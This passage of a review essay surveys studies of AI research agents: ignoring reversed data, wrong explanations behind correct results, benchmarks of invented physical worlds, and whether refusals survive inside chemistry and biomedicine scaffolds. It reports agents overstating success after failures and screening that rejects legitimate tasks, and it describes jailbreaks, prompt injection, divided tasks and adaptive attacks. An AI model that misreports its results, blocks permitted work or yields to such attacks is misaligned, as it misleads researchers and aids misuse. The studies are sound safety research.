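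The official scoring gave full marks to all 16 runs after the deletion. After the exchange, it gave full marks to the 11 runs that kept PECAM1 and none to the five that followed the data.

### When prior knowledge is a good reason

Keeping PECAM1 may be reasonable. Read literally, the question is about which gene the original scientists used, and editing a file does not change that. A biologist would also have good reason to doubt the edited data. Suppose that, before seeing the data, they put the chance that PAX7 marks these cells at 1 in 10,000 and the chance that someone mixed up two genes in the file at 1 in 1,000. Either would produce the reversed data, so after seeing the data they should still consider a mix-up ten times as likely as PAX7 marking the cells.

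Some agents reasoned in this way. One reversed file showed rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment of the eye's rod cells, as most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the rhodopsin column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. Zhang and Li had altered that column, so the agent was right to be suspicious, but its answer counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

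The measure can also miss cases where an agent used the data. If memory and data both point to PECAM1, an agent may analyse the data properly and still give the same answer when the data are removed. The result therefore does not show that the Claude agents ignored the data in the other 59% of runs, but it does mean that their 95% accuracy cannot establish how well they analyse data.

However, distrust of strange data explains only part of what happened. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions, in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% overall. In most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict. A careful scientist who overrules a measurement says so, so that others can check whether the file or the textbook is wrong.

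To separate prior knowledge from skill at analysis, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their accuracy with data barely changed, from 94% to 91%. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but their knowledge of the named genes had apparently interfered with it, although the codes also removed other clues that the names carry.

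The multiple-choice format caused some of the remaining failures. When a gene was deleted, agents could still find it by elimination, even if it was labelled with a code. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to the 18 original questions, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was withdrawn and never when the data were intact. Agents doing real research can rarely work by elimination because they aren't given a short list of possible answers.

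An agent can also follow the evidence and still get the answer wrong. Zhang and Li gave the agents four artificial genetics problems that memory does little to help solve. One was to compare how strongly DNA forms loops in patients and in healthy people. Opus estimated a difference of 1.87, while the true value was 2.40. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, its estimate became −1.87 and the true value −2.40. Opus had followed the reversal exactly, but both estimates were too far off to earn any marks.

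These results are somewhat encouraging for unfamiliar problems, since agents relied on the data when they had little else to go on. Surprising findings about familiar things, such as the diffraction pattern Shechtman saw in 1982, are harder because the data contradict the agent's strong expectations, as they did in the reversed files.

### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also use its data, find something that works, and be wrong about why. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this with a simulated light sensor embedded in ice. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives.

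A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so some of its light reaches the sensor in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light spreads over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell them apart is to calculate

f = (photons arriving within 1 nanosecond of the first) / (all photons in the event)

At a distance of 10 metres, the average is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

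In three of the five runs with open-ended instructions, the agent calculated a slightly different quantity, the share of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates the two well. The agent explained this by saying that electrons produce the more concentrated early burst, but the 1-nanosecond measure shows the opposite on the same data.

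The agent's measure worked because electron events had more photons than muon events. A typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event 14, so an electron event was more likely to include a few very late photons that stretched its duration. If the last photon arrives after 60 nanoseconds, for example, the first quarter of the event lasts 15 nanoseconds and includes the whole shower. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappeared, which the agent's explanation gave no reason to expect.

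Eulig found right results with wrong explanations in 4 of 20 runs with Opus and in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The abstract of *Position* on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the Gemini count as 4 of 8. In the full paper, Eulig classes the fourth Gemini run as an ordinary failure because recalculating from the run's own data did not confirm its result.

The remaining case with Opus shows that an agent can follow the evidence at one step and not at the next. Eulig put a false claim about electrons in the instructions for five runs, and the agent rejected it in all five after looking at the data. In one of those runs, it then chose the overall spread of arrival times as its measure. Its reason was that muon light is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but the figure in its own table was 6.7.

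When the instructions supplied the correct formula, the agent applied it properly in all five runs and noted that the formula became unreliable at 25 metres. Eulig concludes that such agents are reliable as tools but not as co-authors.

Eulig tests for a wrong explanation by deriving a prediction from it for conditions the agent did not use as support, then comparing that prediction with data. This exposed four of the seven cases. Exposing the other three required someone who already knew a better measure. An explanation that passes the test could still be wrong. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, another ICML 2026 paper, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations.

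Eulig classified all the runs alone, used a single simulation and designed the tests after seeing the failures, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Eulig also accepts that outcomes are sometimes enough. If a laboratory will only use a measure at 10 metres, and has tested it there, a wrong explanation does no harm. But scientific claims usually extend beyond the conditions in which they were tested, and people then rely on the explanation to judge where the claims will hold.

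### Testing use of evidence in open research

A right answer alone does not show that the agent used the evidence, because in Zhang and Li's experiment agents that had no data still got most of the answers right. It is harder to say how often agents neglect their evidence in open research, and whether their conclusions suffer. The 25,000-run study covers long tasks but infers neglect from what the models wrote. Zhang and Li tested neglect directly, but on short multiple-choice questions that agents typically finished in half a minute.

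Combining the two methods would give a better answer. Researchers could take long runs, replace each result that a labeller marked as unused with one that contradicts the agent's conclusion, and let the agent continue. As a control, they could resume the same runs unchanged. If the conclusion often changed, the agent had been using evidence that its written reasoning did not mention, and the 68% figure overstates how often agents ignore evidence. If it rarely changed, the labels are sound, and researchers could then ask whether agents that leave more evidence unused also do worse when conditions change.

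The tasks should have open answers, and some should disguise names, so that the agent can't rely on memory. An agent should get credit for reporting that a file looks corrupted if it gives its reasons. Human scientists should do the same tasks, since nobody knows how often it is normal to neglect evidence.

The result would show how well test scores predict performance on new problems. If the agents that score best on familiar questions also do best on disguised and altered ones, laboratories can keep choosing agents by their scores. If the rankings differ, as they did among Zhang and Li's six agents (too few for statistical significance), developers would need to publish results on altered data alongside ordinary accuracy. The experiment would need current models, because those in the 25,000-run study date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may use evidence differently.

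## Have stronger models outgrown the reasoning problem?

Claims about what language models can't reason through have gone out of date before. Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers held that LLMs could not manage deep logical or scientific argument at all, and some of their best evidence came from planning puzzles. A typical puzzle gives the model a starting arrangement of blocks, a target arrangement and a list of permitted moves, and asks for a sequence of moves from one to the other. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 produced a working plan for about 12% of problems on average. It solved almost none when the names of objects and moves were replaced with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged. The paper concluded that the model was retrieving familiar patterns rather than working out the consequences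 of each move. Tang and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in this period and listed weak reasoning among the models' basic faults.

The planning result was soon out of date. In September 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before answering, and it solved nearly all the ordinary block puzzles and about half of the disguised ones. Mathematicians stayed cautious for longer. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) quotes Timothy Gowers, who thought in late 2025 that an LLM was not yet likely to "have the main idea for solving a difficult problem".

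A year later that was out of date too. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The company published the proof, along with a version in the proof assistant Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed it, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean had certified the proof and that experts had worked through it and understood it.

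General-purpose models have also had some success in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes proteins that the models designed by reasoning and writing code. The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for every target. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though the two rates come from separate experiments. In a second round, the researchers tested 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 (70%) bound.

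The LLMs of late 2026 can therefore sustain a long argument. But a model could be excellent at proofs and still be poor at finding things out by experiment.

### Proofs and experiments

A proof assistant checks each proof within seconds, so faulty proofs waste only computing time. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the proof assistant will identify it. For this kind of work, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is right) is a fair measure of what the system can do.

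Wrong explanations are harder to rule out by experiment. Suppose an agent proposes 100 explanations, of which five are right, and tests each one once. The test always supports a right explanation, but because of noise it also supports a wrong one 5% of the time. About five of the 95 wrong explanations will pass, as will all five right ones, so nearly half the explanations the agent accepts will be wrong. The agent can repeat the tests, but each may take weeks, and a fault in the apparatus will give the same misleading result every time.

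The agent also has to choose the right test, since many experiments would give the same result whichever explanation was true. In the friction example, a reading with the block lifted clear would help explain the extra force, but another reading under a heavier load would not. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology to this dependence on laboratory work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* draws the same contrast between biology and mathematics.

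It is still unclear, then, whether a model can choose informative experiments and give up an explanation that doesn't fit the results. Researchers can study this in simulated worlds, where they know the true answer and the agent can find it only by experimenting.

### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) presents 22 worlds of moving particles that obey unfamiliar laws. In some worlds the force between particles reverses direction periodically, and in others invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent is told only that the laws may differ from ours. In each of up to 16 rounds, it places test particles, sets their speeds and charges, chooses when to measure, and receives their positions with 5% noise. It can also propose a law and have a program fit the constants.

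At the end, the agent submits a written explanation and a Python function that predicts motion. To pass, the function's squared error on new particles must be below 10% of the variance in their motion, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a human-written rubric. Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models, five times in each world.

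| Model | Mean explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The best agent could thus find the laws of half the worlds given five attempts, but a laboratory that ran it once would get the right law about a quarter of the time. The two leading models ran at their default reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning effort.

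Better predictions did not always come with better explanations. GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' motion more accurately than Opus 4.7, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the constants. Opus 4.7's explanations improved as it ran more experiments, and it learned more from experiments it chose than from random ones.

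In the eleven public worlds, Opus 4.7 failed the prediction test in 30 of 55 runs and GPT-5.5 failed it in 20 of 55. The researchers also analysed each of these failures and attributed it to the one missing ability that would most plausibly have changed the outcome.

| What the agent failed to do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Design experiments that separate rival explanations | 8 | 1 |
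| Simulate close encounters between particles properly | 2 | 8 |
| Write code that matched its own explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Respond to warnings from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |
| Continue experimenting for long enough | 3 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 50 failures, in the third and fourth rows, were mainly programming errors. In one world, GPT-5.5 identified the correct force in four of five runs but failed because its simulation broke down when a particle passed straight through the centre. Better coding would fix these failures without any change in scientific judgement.

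The failures in worlds with hidden structure are more worrying. One world had ten invisible sources of force, and no agent proposed that anything was hidden. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In another world, particles that looked alike had three different strengths of interaction. In two runs, the agent worked this out from the data, then discarded it as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). These agents had the crucial evidence and dismissed it, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it submitted the isopropyl ester.

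The counts are rough because Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own, and had to assign each one a single cause even when two contributed.

### Planning a study and judging its result

In a research project, unlike in a simulated particle world, the agent must also decide what would count as an answer. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions from 30 published papers on the behaviour of LLMs. Each agent received a question and the datasets, but not the original experimental design or conclusion, and had to plan a study, run it and report what it found.

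A grading model split the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compared them. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score combines them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with an average F₁ of 46.7 out of 100. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the older o4-mini. Scores for the same task often varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues ran most of the experiments in August 2025, so the models tested are more than a year old.

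Agents did well when the question largely dictated the procedure. On a task that asked how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in its input, the best agent scored 91.7. They did badly when they had to invent a control. To test whether a patient's race affects a model's medical predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added a single race label and compared the results. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. None scored above 34.2, and two scored zero. Across the whole test, most errors came from planning the study or drawing the conclusion, and few came from writing or running code.

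An agent could lose marks for a valid finding that the paper didn't contain, but Wang and colleagues found that only 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims were plausible alternatives. Most contradicted the published result or had nothing to do with the question.

Trehan and Chopra went a step further and let agents pursue new ideas. They built a pipeline of six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for the programming, and tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring faults:

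- Habits from training data. Told to search for the newest version of a software library, the agent skipped the search and installed an old one.
- Drift from the plan. When a training run stalled after 1% of its steps, the agent replaced the method under study with a simpler one.
- Lost context. The agent made up new settings partway through a project and did not look up the ones in its plan.
- Overexcitement. It reported success after obvious failures and described modest results as the first of their kind.
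- Thin knowledge of the field. It went on to test a hypothesis when its baseline, the standard method for comparison, was performing 95% below published results.
- Weak scientific taste. It planned one experiment with a single random starting point, so nobody could have told an effect from chance.

The first three are partly problems of software and memory, which larger context windows or better records may reduce. The last three concern judgement. An agent that treats a broken baseline as good enough will draw a worthless conclusion however well it remembers the plan. Trehan and Chopra observed these faults but did not count them, and four ideas are too few to show how common any of them is.

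### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

Scientists sometimes propose that an expected effect is absent, for instance that a popular drug doesn't lengthen survival. Such a null hypothesis can end an unproductive line of work. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that language models seldom suggest one.

In the study, which first appeared in June 2026, models read a puzzle from a scientist's preprint and proposed hypotheses to explain it. The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate the hypotheses, and 6,749 took part. Human authors rarely proposed substantive null hypotheses, and every model proposed them far less often. A classifier identified the null hypotheses, so this finding does not depend on the scientists' ratings. The gap remained when models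 had more information or could search the web.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training text, which leaves out most failures, as Bisht and colleagues also argue. However, the comparison isn't an experiment, and human authors had their own preliminary results and experience to draw on, which could explain why they sometimes expected nothing to happen. The study also covers only one round of suggestions from general-purpose models, and an agent that can run tests and revise its ideas might behave differently.

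In the same study, reasoning models did match the human authors in the range of hypotheses they produced, whereas models without extended reasoning tended to converge on similar ones. A model can evidently learn to propose more varied effects without learning to propose that there is no effect.

Models were also poor judges of hypotheses, but training helped. Given two hypotheses, existing judge models did little better than chance at picking the one experts had rated higher. Bao and colleagues then trained models on the experts' preferences. Their biology model picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time, whereas independent reviewers of conference papers agree with one another in only 61% of such comparisons. This supports training models specifically for scientific judgement rather than expecting it to come with general progress.

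### Results from autumn 2026

Two studies tested some of the models that were new in autumn 2026. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), published in November, uses 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, including ecology, chemical kinetics and networks. A program generates each system from a private random seed, so no model can have seen it in training. The agent has a budget for experiments and must work out which quantities matter, whether some are hidden and how they affect one another. It writes its answer as a set of equations with unknown coefficients, which a separate program then estimates. For a typical system to count as solved, the equations must predict its behaviour under new conditions with an error below a tenth of the system's own variation.

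GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems (60%) and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38 (48%). The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while nine conventional equation-finding methods solved 14 between them. By this measure, the best agents are already useful for building models from data.

The design also shows that most of the agents that failed had adequate data but wrote the wrong equations. For each of the 490 failed investigations, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data the agent had collected, leaving the coefficients open. The result passed the test in 268 cases (55%), and in another 180 it passed when the fitting started from the true coefficients. In the remaining 42, the data could not determine the answer.

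One of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's failures shows how this can happen. The agent was modelling two populations, and its final revision cut the error on its own data by 76%. At the lowest food supply, the revised equation for the second population, b, was

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

When b is below 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97, the first term is larger and the population shrinks. Above that value, the second term is larger and the population grows without limit. In the agent's runs at that food supply, b never went above 0.97, so they didn't reveal the problem. On new conditions, the error rose from 0.29 to 126. Across all nine models, the final equations predicted worse than an earlier version in 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission. Ji and colleagues point out that agents could have caught such mistakes by testing each candidate equation where it was most likely to fail.

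Hidden quantities accounted for only part of the difficulty. Among deterministic dynamical systems other than networks, agents solved 71% of those in which they could measure every quantity and 23% of those with hidden quantities. When Ji and colleagues revealed the hidden quantities in 18 systems, four agents, including the two leaders, improved only from 8 successes in 72 attempts to 17. Agents can also solve a system without explaining it correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved one ecology system with equations in which the wrong population used up each resource.

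In these tests the agent knows that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that hint in October (*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, 2026). They put agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes, let them build instruments, and told them only to explore and report what they learned. In 14 versions of the room, one physical law differed from ours. In one, heavier objects fell more slowly.

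GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, never did both. Of GPT-6 Astra's reports, 97.6% had adequate evidence for what they claimed, but most described only part of the law. Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports justified every claim it made.

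Some agents saw the anomaly and ignored it. In one room, a ball that had been at rest began to move by itself. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test to investigate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. With three runs per room, that is 12 out of 42 runs instead of 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the agent stopped after about 40 either way.

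### Will this gap close too?

Optimists can reply that critics have repeatedly mistaken temporary weaknesses for permanent ones. The planning puzzles are one example, and DiscoverPhysics may be another, since GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of its worlds in one attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, saw a similar trend at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They hid about five rules in each of five invented worlds and tested models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores rose sharply in the six months to June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, but neither of the two newest models found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. The scores are also generous, because they count the best of three runs and don't penalise false rules.

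Better software may also help. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes the agent test rival laws against each other, then write down a prediction before trying the surviving law on a new case. On simulated reactor tasks, GPT-5.4 completed most of the attempts with this scaffold and none with the alternatives. This suggests that the fault can be repaired without changing the model, although the tasks all follow the same pattern, which suits the scaffold.

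The strongest reason for doubt is that a program can score every attempt at these tests, as it can in mathematics, because the researchers know the true law. Developers can therefore train a model on thousands of such worlds. Wiemann and colleagues expect such training could raise scores on DiscoverPhysics, since models often succeed on one attempt in five, but they warn that the skill might not carry over to real science. A higher score could therefore mean only that models have learned to handle simulated worlds.

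The optimists' forecast can still be tested. *Unsatz* can generate unlimited new systems and half of the DiscoverPhysics worlds are private, so researchers can give each new generation of models an equally unfamiliar test. If the optimists are right, agents should eventually solve systems with hidden quantities about as often as those without, and should need only one attempt to pass worlds that now take them five. They should also investigate anomalies that nobody has told them to look for. If agents' predictions keep improving but they still explain away the anomalies in their data, the optimists will have been wrong about this weakness.

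Agents that succeeded in simulation would then need to succeed in the laboratory, where no program contains the answer. Agents and experts in the field, given equal budgets, could each choose experiments on an open question and register their explanations and predictions before anyone ran the tests. Agents that matched the experts across several fields, including on questions where the expected effect turned out to be absent, would have largely outgrown the problem. If they matched the experts only where results were quick and clear, laboratories would still need people to choose the slow experiments and interpret their results.

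## Do a model's safety refusals hold inside a scientific agent?

An agent that can design a protein or plan a synthesis could do so for someone who means harm, so developers train their models to refuse some requests. They can test those refusals in conversation, but a laboratory runs the model inside a scaffold that adds instructions, tools and a long history. A model that refuses a request in conversation may not refuse it inside the scaffold.

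### How refusals work and why they fail

Refusal is a learned response rather than a fixed rule. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) lists the common ways to produce it. Developers can write standing instructions that tell the model to avoid dangerous topics, or train it on sample requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers adjust its weights to make the preferred kind more likely. After this training, the model is far more likely to begin its reply to a dangerous question with a refusal than with an answer, but it usually still has the knowledge needed to answer.

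Refusals can fail because the training that teaches a model to refuse also rewards it for following instructions and being useful. When a request is plainly harmful, the training to refuse usually outweighs the training to help. A jailbreak reverses this by changing the request's wording or context.

Refusals can also fail because safety training can't cover every way of wording a dangerous request. Even after training on many thousands of examples, a model may correctly interpret a request that resembles none of them and answer it. It may also refuse a harmless question that resembles the dangerous examples.

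Someone seeking a harmful answer needs only one success. If a model refuses 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This probability, called pass@k for k attempts, is therefore a sensible measure of misuse risk.

A jailbreak may make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Because the drop in accuracy varied so much, the researchers expect that attackers can find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

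### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and divided tasks

People can misuse an agent in three main ways, which call for different protection.

| Method | Who is responsible | How it reaches the model | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | In the user's own request | Refusal training, or screening of requests and answers |
| Prompt injection | Usually an outsider | In a document, tool result or stored memory | Treating outside text as data, and checking that each action serves the user's task |
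| Divided task | The user | In several requests that each look harmless | Records that link the requests |

Refusal training mainly addresses jailbreaks. It protects less against prompt injection, because the hidden instruction need not be dangerous in itself. For example, a web page could contain an instruction to leave one compound out of a comparison. No safety policy forbids that, and a user might reasonably ask for the same thing, so the model has little reason to refuse. The comparison would still be wrong, and the user would not know why.

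A divided task is difficult for a different reason. The model may correctly judge each request to be routine, and only someone who saw all the requests together could recognise the aim. A scaffold can also divide a task during ordinary planning, even when nobody intends to deceive the model. If it sends each step in a separate call, the model may never see the whole request.

### Why an agent raises the stakes

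A chatbot's harmful answer is limited to what the model remembers and may contain errors that make it useless. An agent can look up missing facts, calculate quantities and test a plan with specialised software. These tools would correct a malicious user's mistakes as well as an honest chemist's. In a laboratory, the agent may also be able to carry out the plan, unless limits on the instruments prevent it.

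Dangerous requests are also harder to recognise in science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of a live vaccine, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question, and the model usually can't check who is asking.

A good score on a standard safety test is weak evidence that a model will refuse dangerous requests in a laboratory. Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, argue that such tests focus more on general facts and social stereotypes than on unsafe experimental protocols, and more on generic attacks than on attacks on automated research. They add that developers can train a model to pass a well-known test without making it much safer.

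### The same models with and without a scaffold

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested whether refusals hold inside scientific agents. They ran each of four OpenAI models alone and inside five scaffolds built for chemistry or biomedicine, including Biomni. The weights stayed the same, so the scaffold was the only intended difference.

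Every system received the same 50 requests for help making a chemical more harmful. The researchers first submitted the requests as written, then tried two simple rewordings. They also used an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps revising a request based on the model's replies. Except in the adaptive attack, each system had three attempts at every request, and the attacker succeeded if at least one of the three responses was harmful. Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.5, decided whether a response gave harmful help.

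In the table below, the first number is the percentage of requests that succeeded as written, and the second is the percentage that succeeded under the adaptive attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 / 56 | 4 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 4 / 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 / 36 | 8 / 60 | 14 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 / 76 | 8 / 60 | 10 / 42 | 4 / 26 |
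| Biomni | 24 / 76 | 14 / 56 | 8 / 50 | 4 / 28 |
| STELLA | 2 / 62 | 4 / 54 | 8 / 50 | 2 / 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 / 58 | 50 / 38 | 28 / 28 | 4 / 8 |

A scaffold can evidently undo a model's refusals even when nobody attempts a jailbreak. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 1 of 50 requests by itself and on 36 of 50 inside DrugAgent. The effect varies greatly between scaffolds and models. STELLA never raised the success rate of harmful requests as written, and no scaffold raised it for GPT-6-Luna. With only 50 requests, differences of two or four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

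The adaptive attack produced larger changes. It succeeded on one request against GPT-5.5 alone and on between 19 and 30 requests when the model was inside a scaffold. These figures probably exaggerate the scaffolds' effect, because the adaptive attack was oddly weak against GPT-5.5 alone, where one of the simple rewordings succeeded on 26% of requests.

A fairer comparison uses the most successful of the four methods against each system. By this measure the increase for GPT-5.5 is much smaller, from 26% for the model alone to between 52% and 60% in the scaffolds. The general finding still holds, since the highest rate was above that of the model alone in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and scaffold, the same in one and lower in one.

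Harmful responses did not always rise when refusals fell. GPT-6-Luna refused 46% of the requests as written, based on a automated search for typical refusal phrases, and 2.7% of its responses counted as harmful. In DrugAgent, it refused 8.7% of the time, and 1.3% of its responses counted as harmful. Many responses must therefore have been neither recognisable refusals nor harmful help. They may have been incomplete or technically wrong, and Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of protection is unlikely to last as models improve.

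On 50 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% by itself, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. STELLA improved the model's answers without making it more likely to comply with the harmful requests as written, while DrugAgent made the answers worse and compliance more likely. Greater capability therefore does not by itself explain the loss of safety.

The cause is still unknown. Switching off STELLA's external tools lowered the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 only from 54% to 52%, and switching off STELLA's memory raised it to 56%. Removing Biomni's tools raised the rate from 56% to 60%. Access to tools seems unlikely to be the main explanation. The remaining candidates are the scaffold's instructions, its repeated calls to the model and the way it organises the work. Telling a model that it is an expert chemist who must complete a task in a fixed format pushes the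 model towards answering, and may also make the setting less familiar as one in which to refuse. But Lee and colleagues call these tests exploratory, because removing one part of a scaffold also changes how the rest works.

Language models judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones were correct. The researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per system. The requests were short and open about their purpose, which should make them easier to refuse than a request from someone posing as an ordinary researcher. The study shows that refusals can weaken inside an agent, but it does not measure how much real danger results.

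### Building defences into the agent

A scaffold can weaken a model's refusals, but its developers might also use it to strengthen them. Zhu and colleagues tried this in May 2025 with SafeScientist, an agent that takes a research task from the first instruction to a finished paper. They added four defences to an agent based on GPT-4o. One screens the user's request, another monitors discussions among the system's agents, a third checks tool calls, and the last reviews the draft paper for ethical problems.

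To test it, they built SciSafetyBench, a set of 240 risky research tasks in six fields. The tasks are split equally into four groups: those where the user openly wants to cause harm, those where the user hides that aim, well-meant tasks that might have harmful consequences, and well-meant tasks that might involve dangerous procedures. Another 120 tasks test whether an agent uses 30 simulated laboratory tools safely.

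The main comparison used 20 biology tasks. GPT-4o scored each result for safety on a scale up to 5.

| System | Tasks rejected | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without request screening | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with request screening | 90% | 4.83 |

The score of 4.83 is inflated because rejected tasks automatically received 5. With screening, SafeScientist rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, which contributed 90 points to a total of about 96.6. The two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without screening, so the whole gain from 3.30 to 4.83 came from rejecting tasks. The rise from 2.45 to 3.30 is more informative because the version without screening completed every task. Zhu and colleagues base their reported 35% improvement on this rise.

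Some of the rejected tasks were probably legitimate. Half the benchmark's tasks come from users with no harmful aim, so a random sample of 20 should contain about ten such tasks. If it did, the system rejected at least eight of them. The comparison included no ordinary, low-risk research, so it cannot show how often screening would block safe work.

The defences did help against deliberate attacks. Across seven methods of disguising a request, GPT-4o alone rejected 25% on average, while the combined screening system rejected 78%. When a malicious instructor tried to make the agent use laboratory tools dangerously, the tool monitor raised the share of safe calls from 5.8% to 47.5%. With well-meaning users, the share rose only from 43.3% to 50.0%, so half of the agent's tool calls still broke a safety rule.

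The problem persists in newer models. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested agents under attack in simulated chemistry and materials work. The agents released complete hazardous procedures in 25.6% of runs without defences, and in 9.2% to 22.5% of runs depending on which of six defences was added.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

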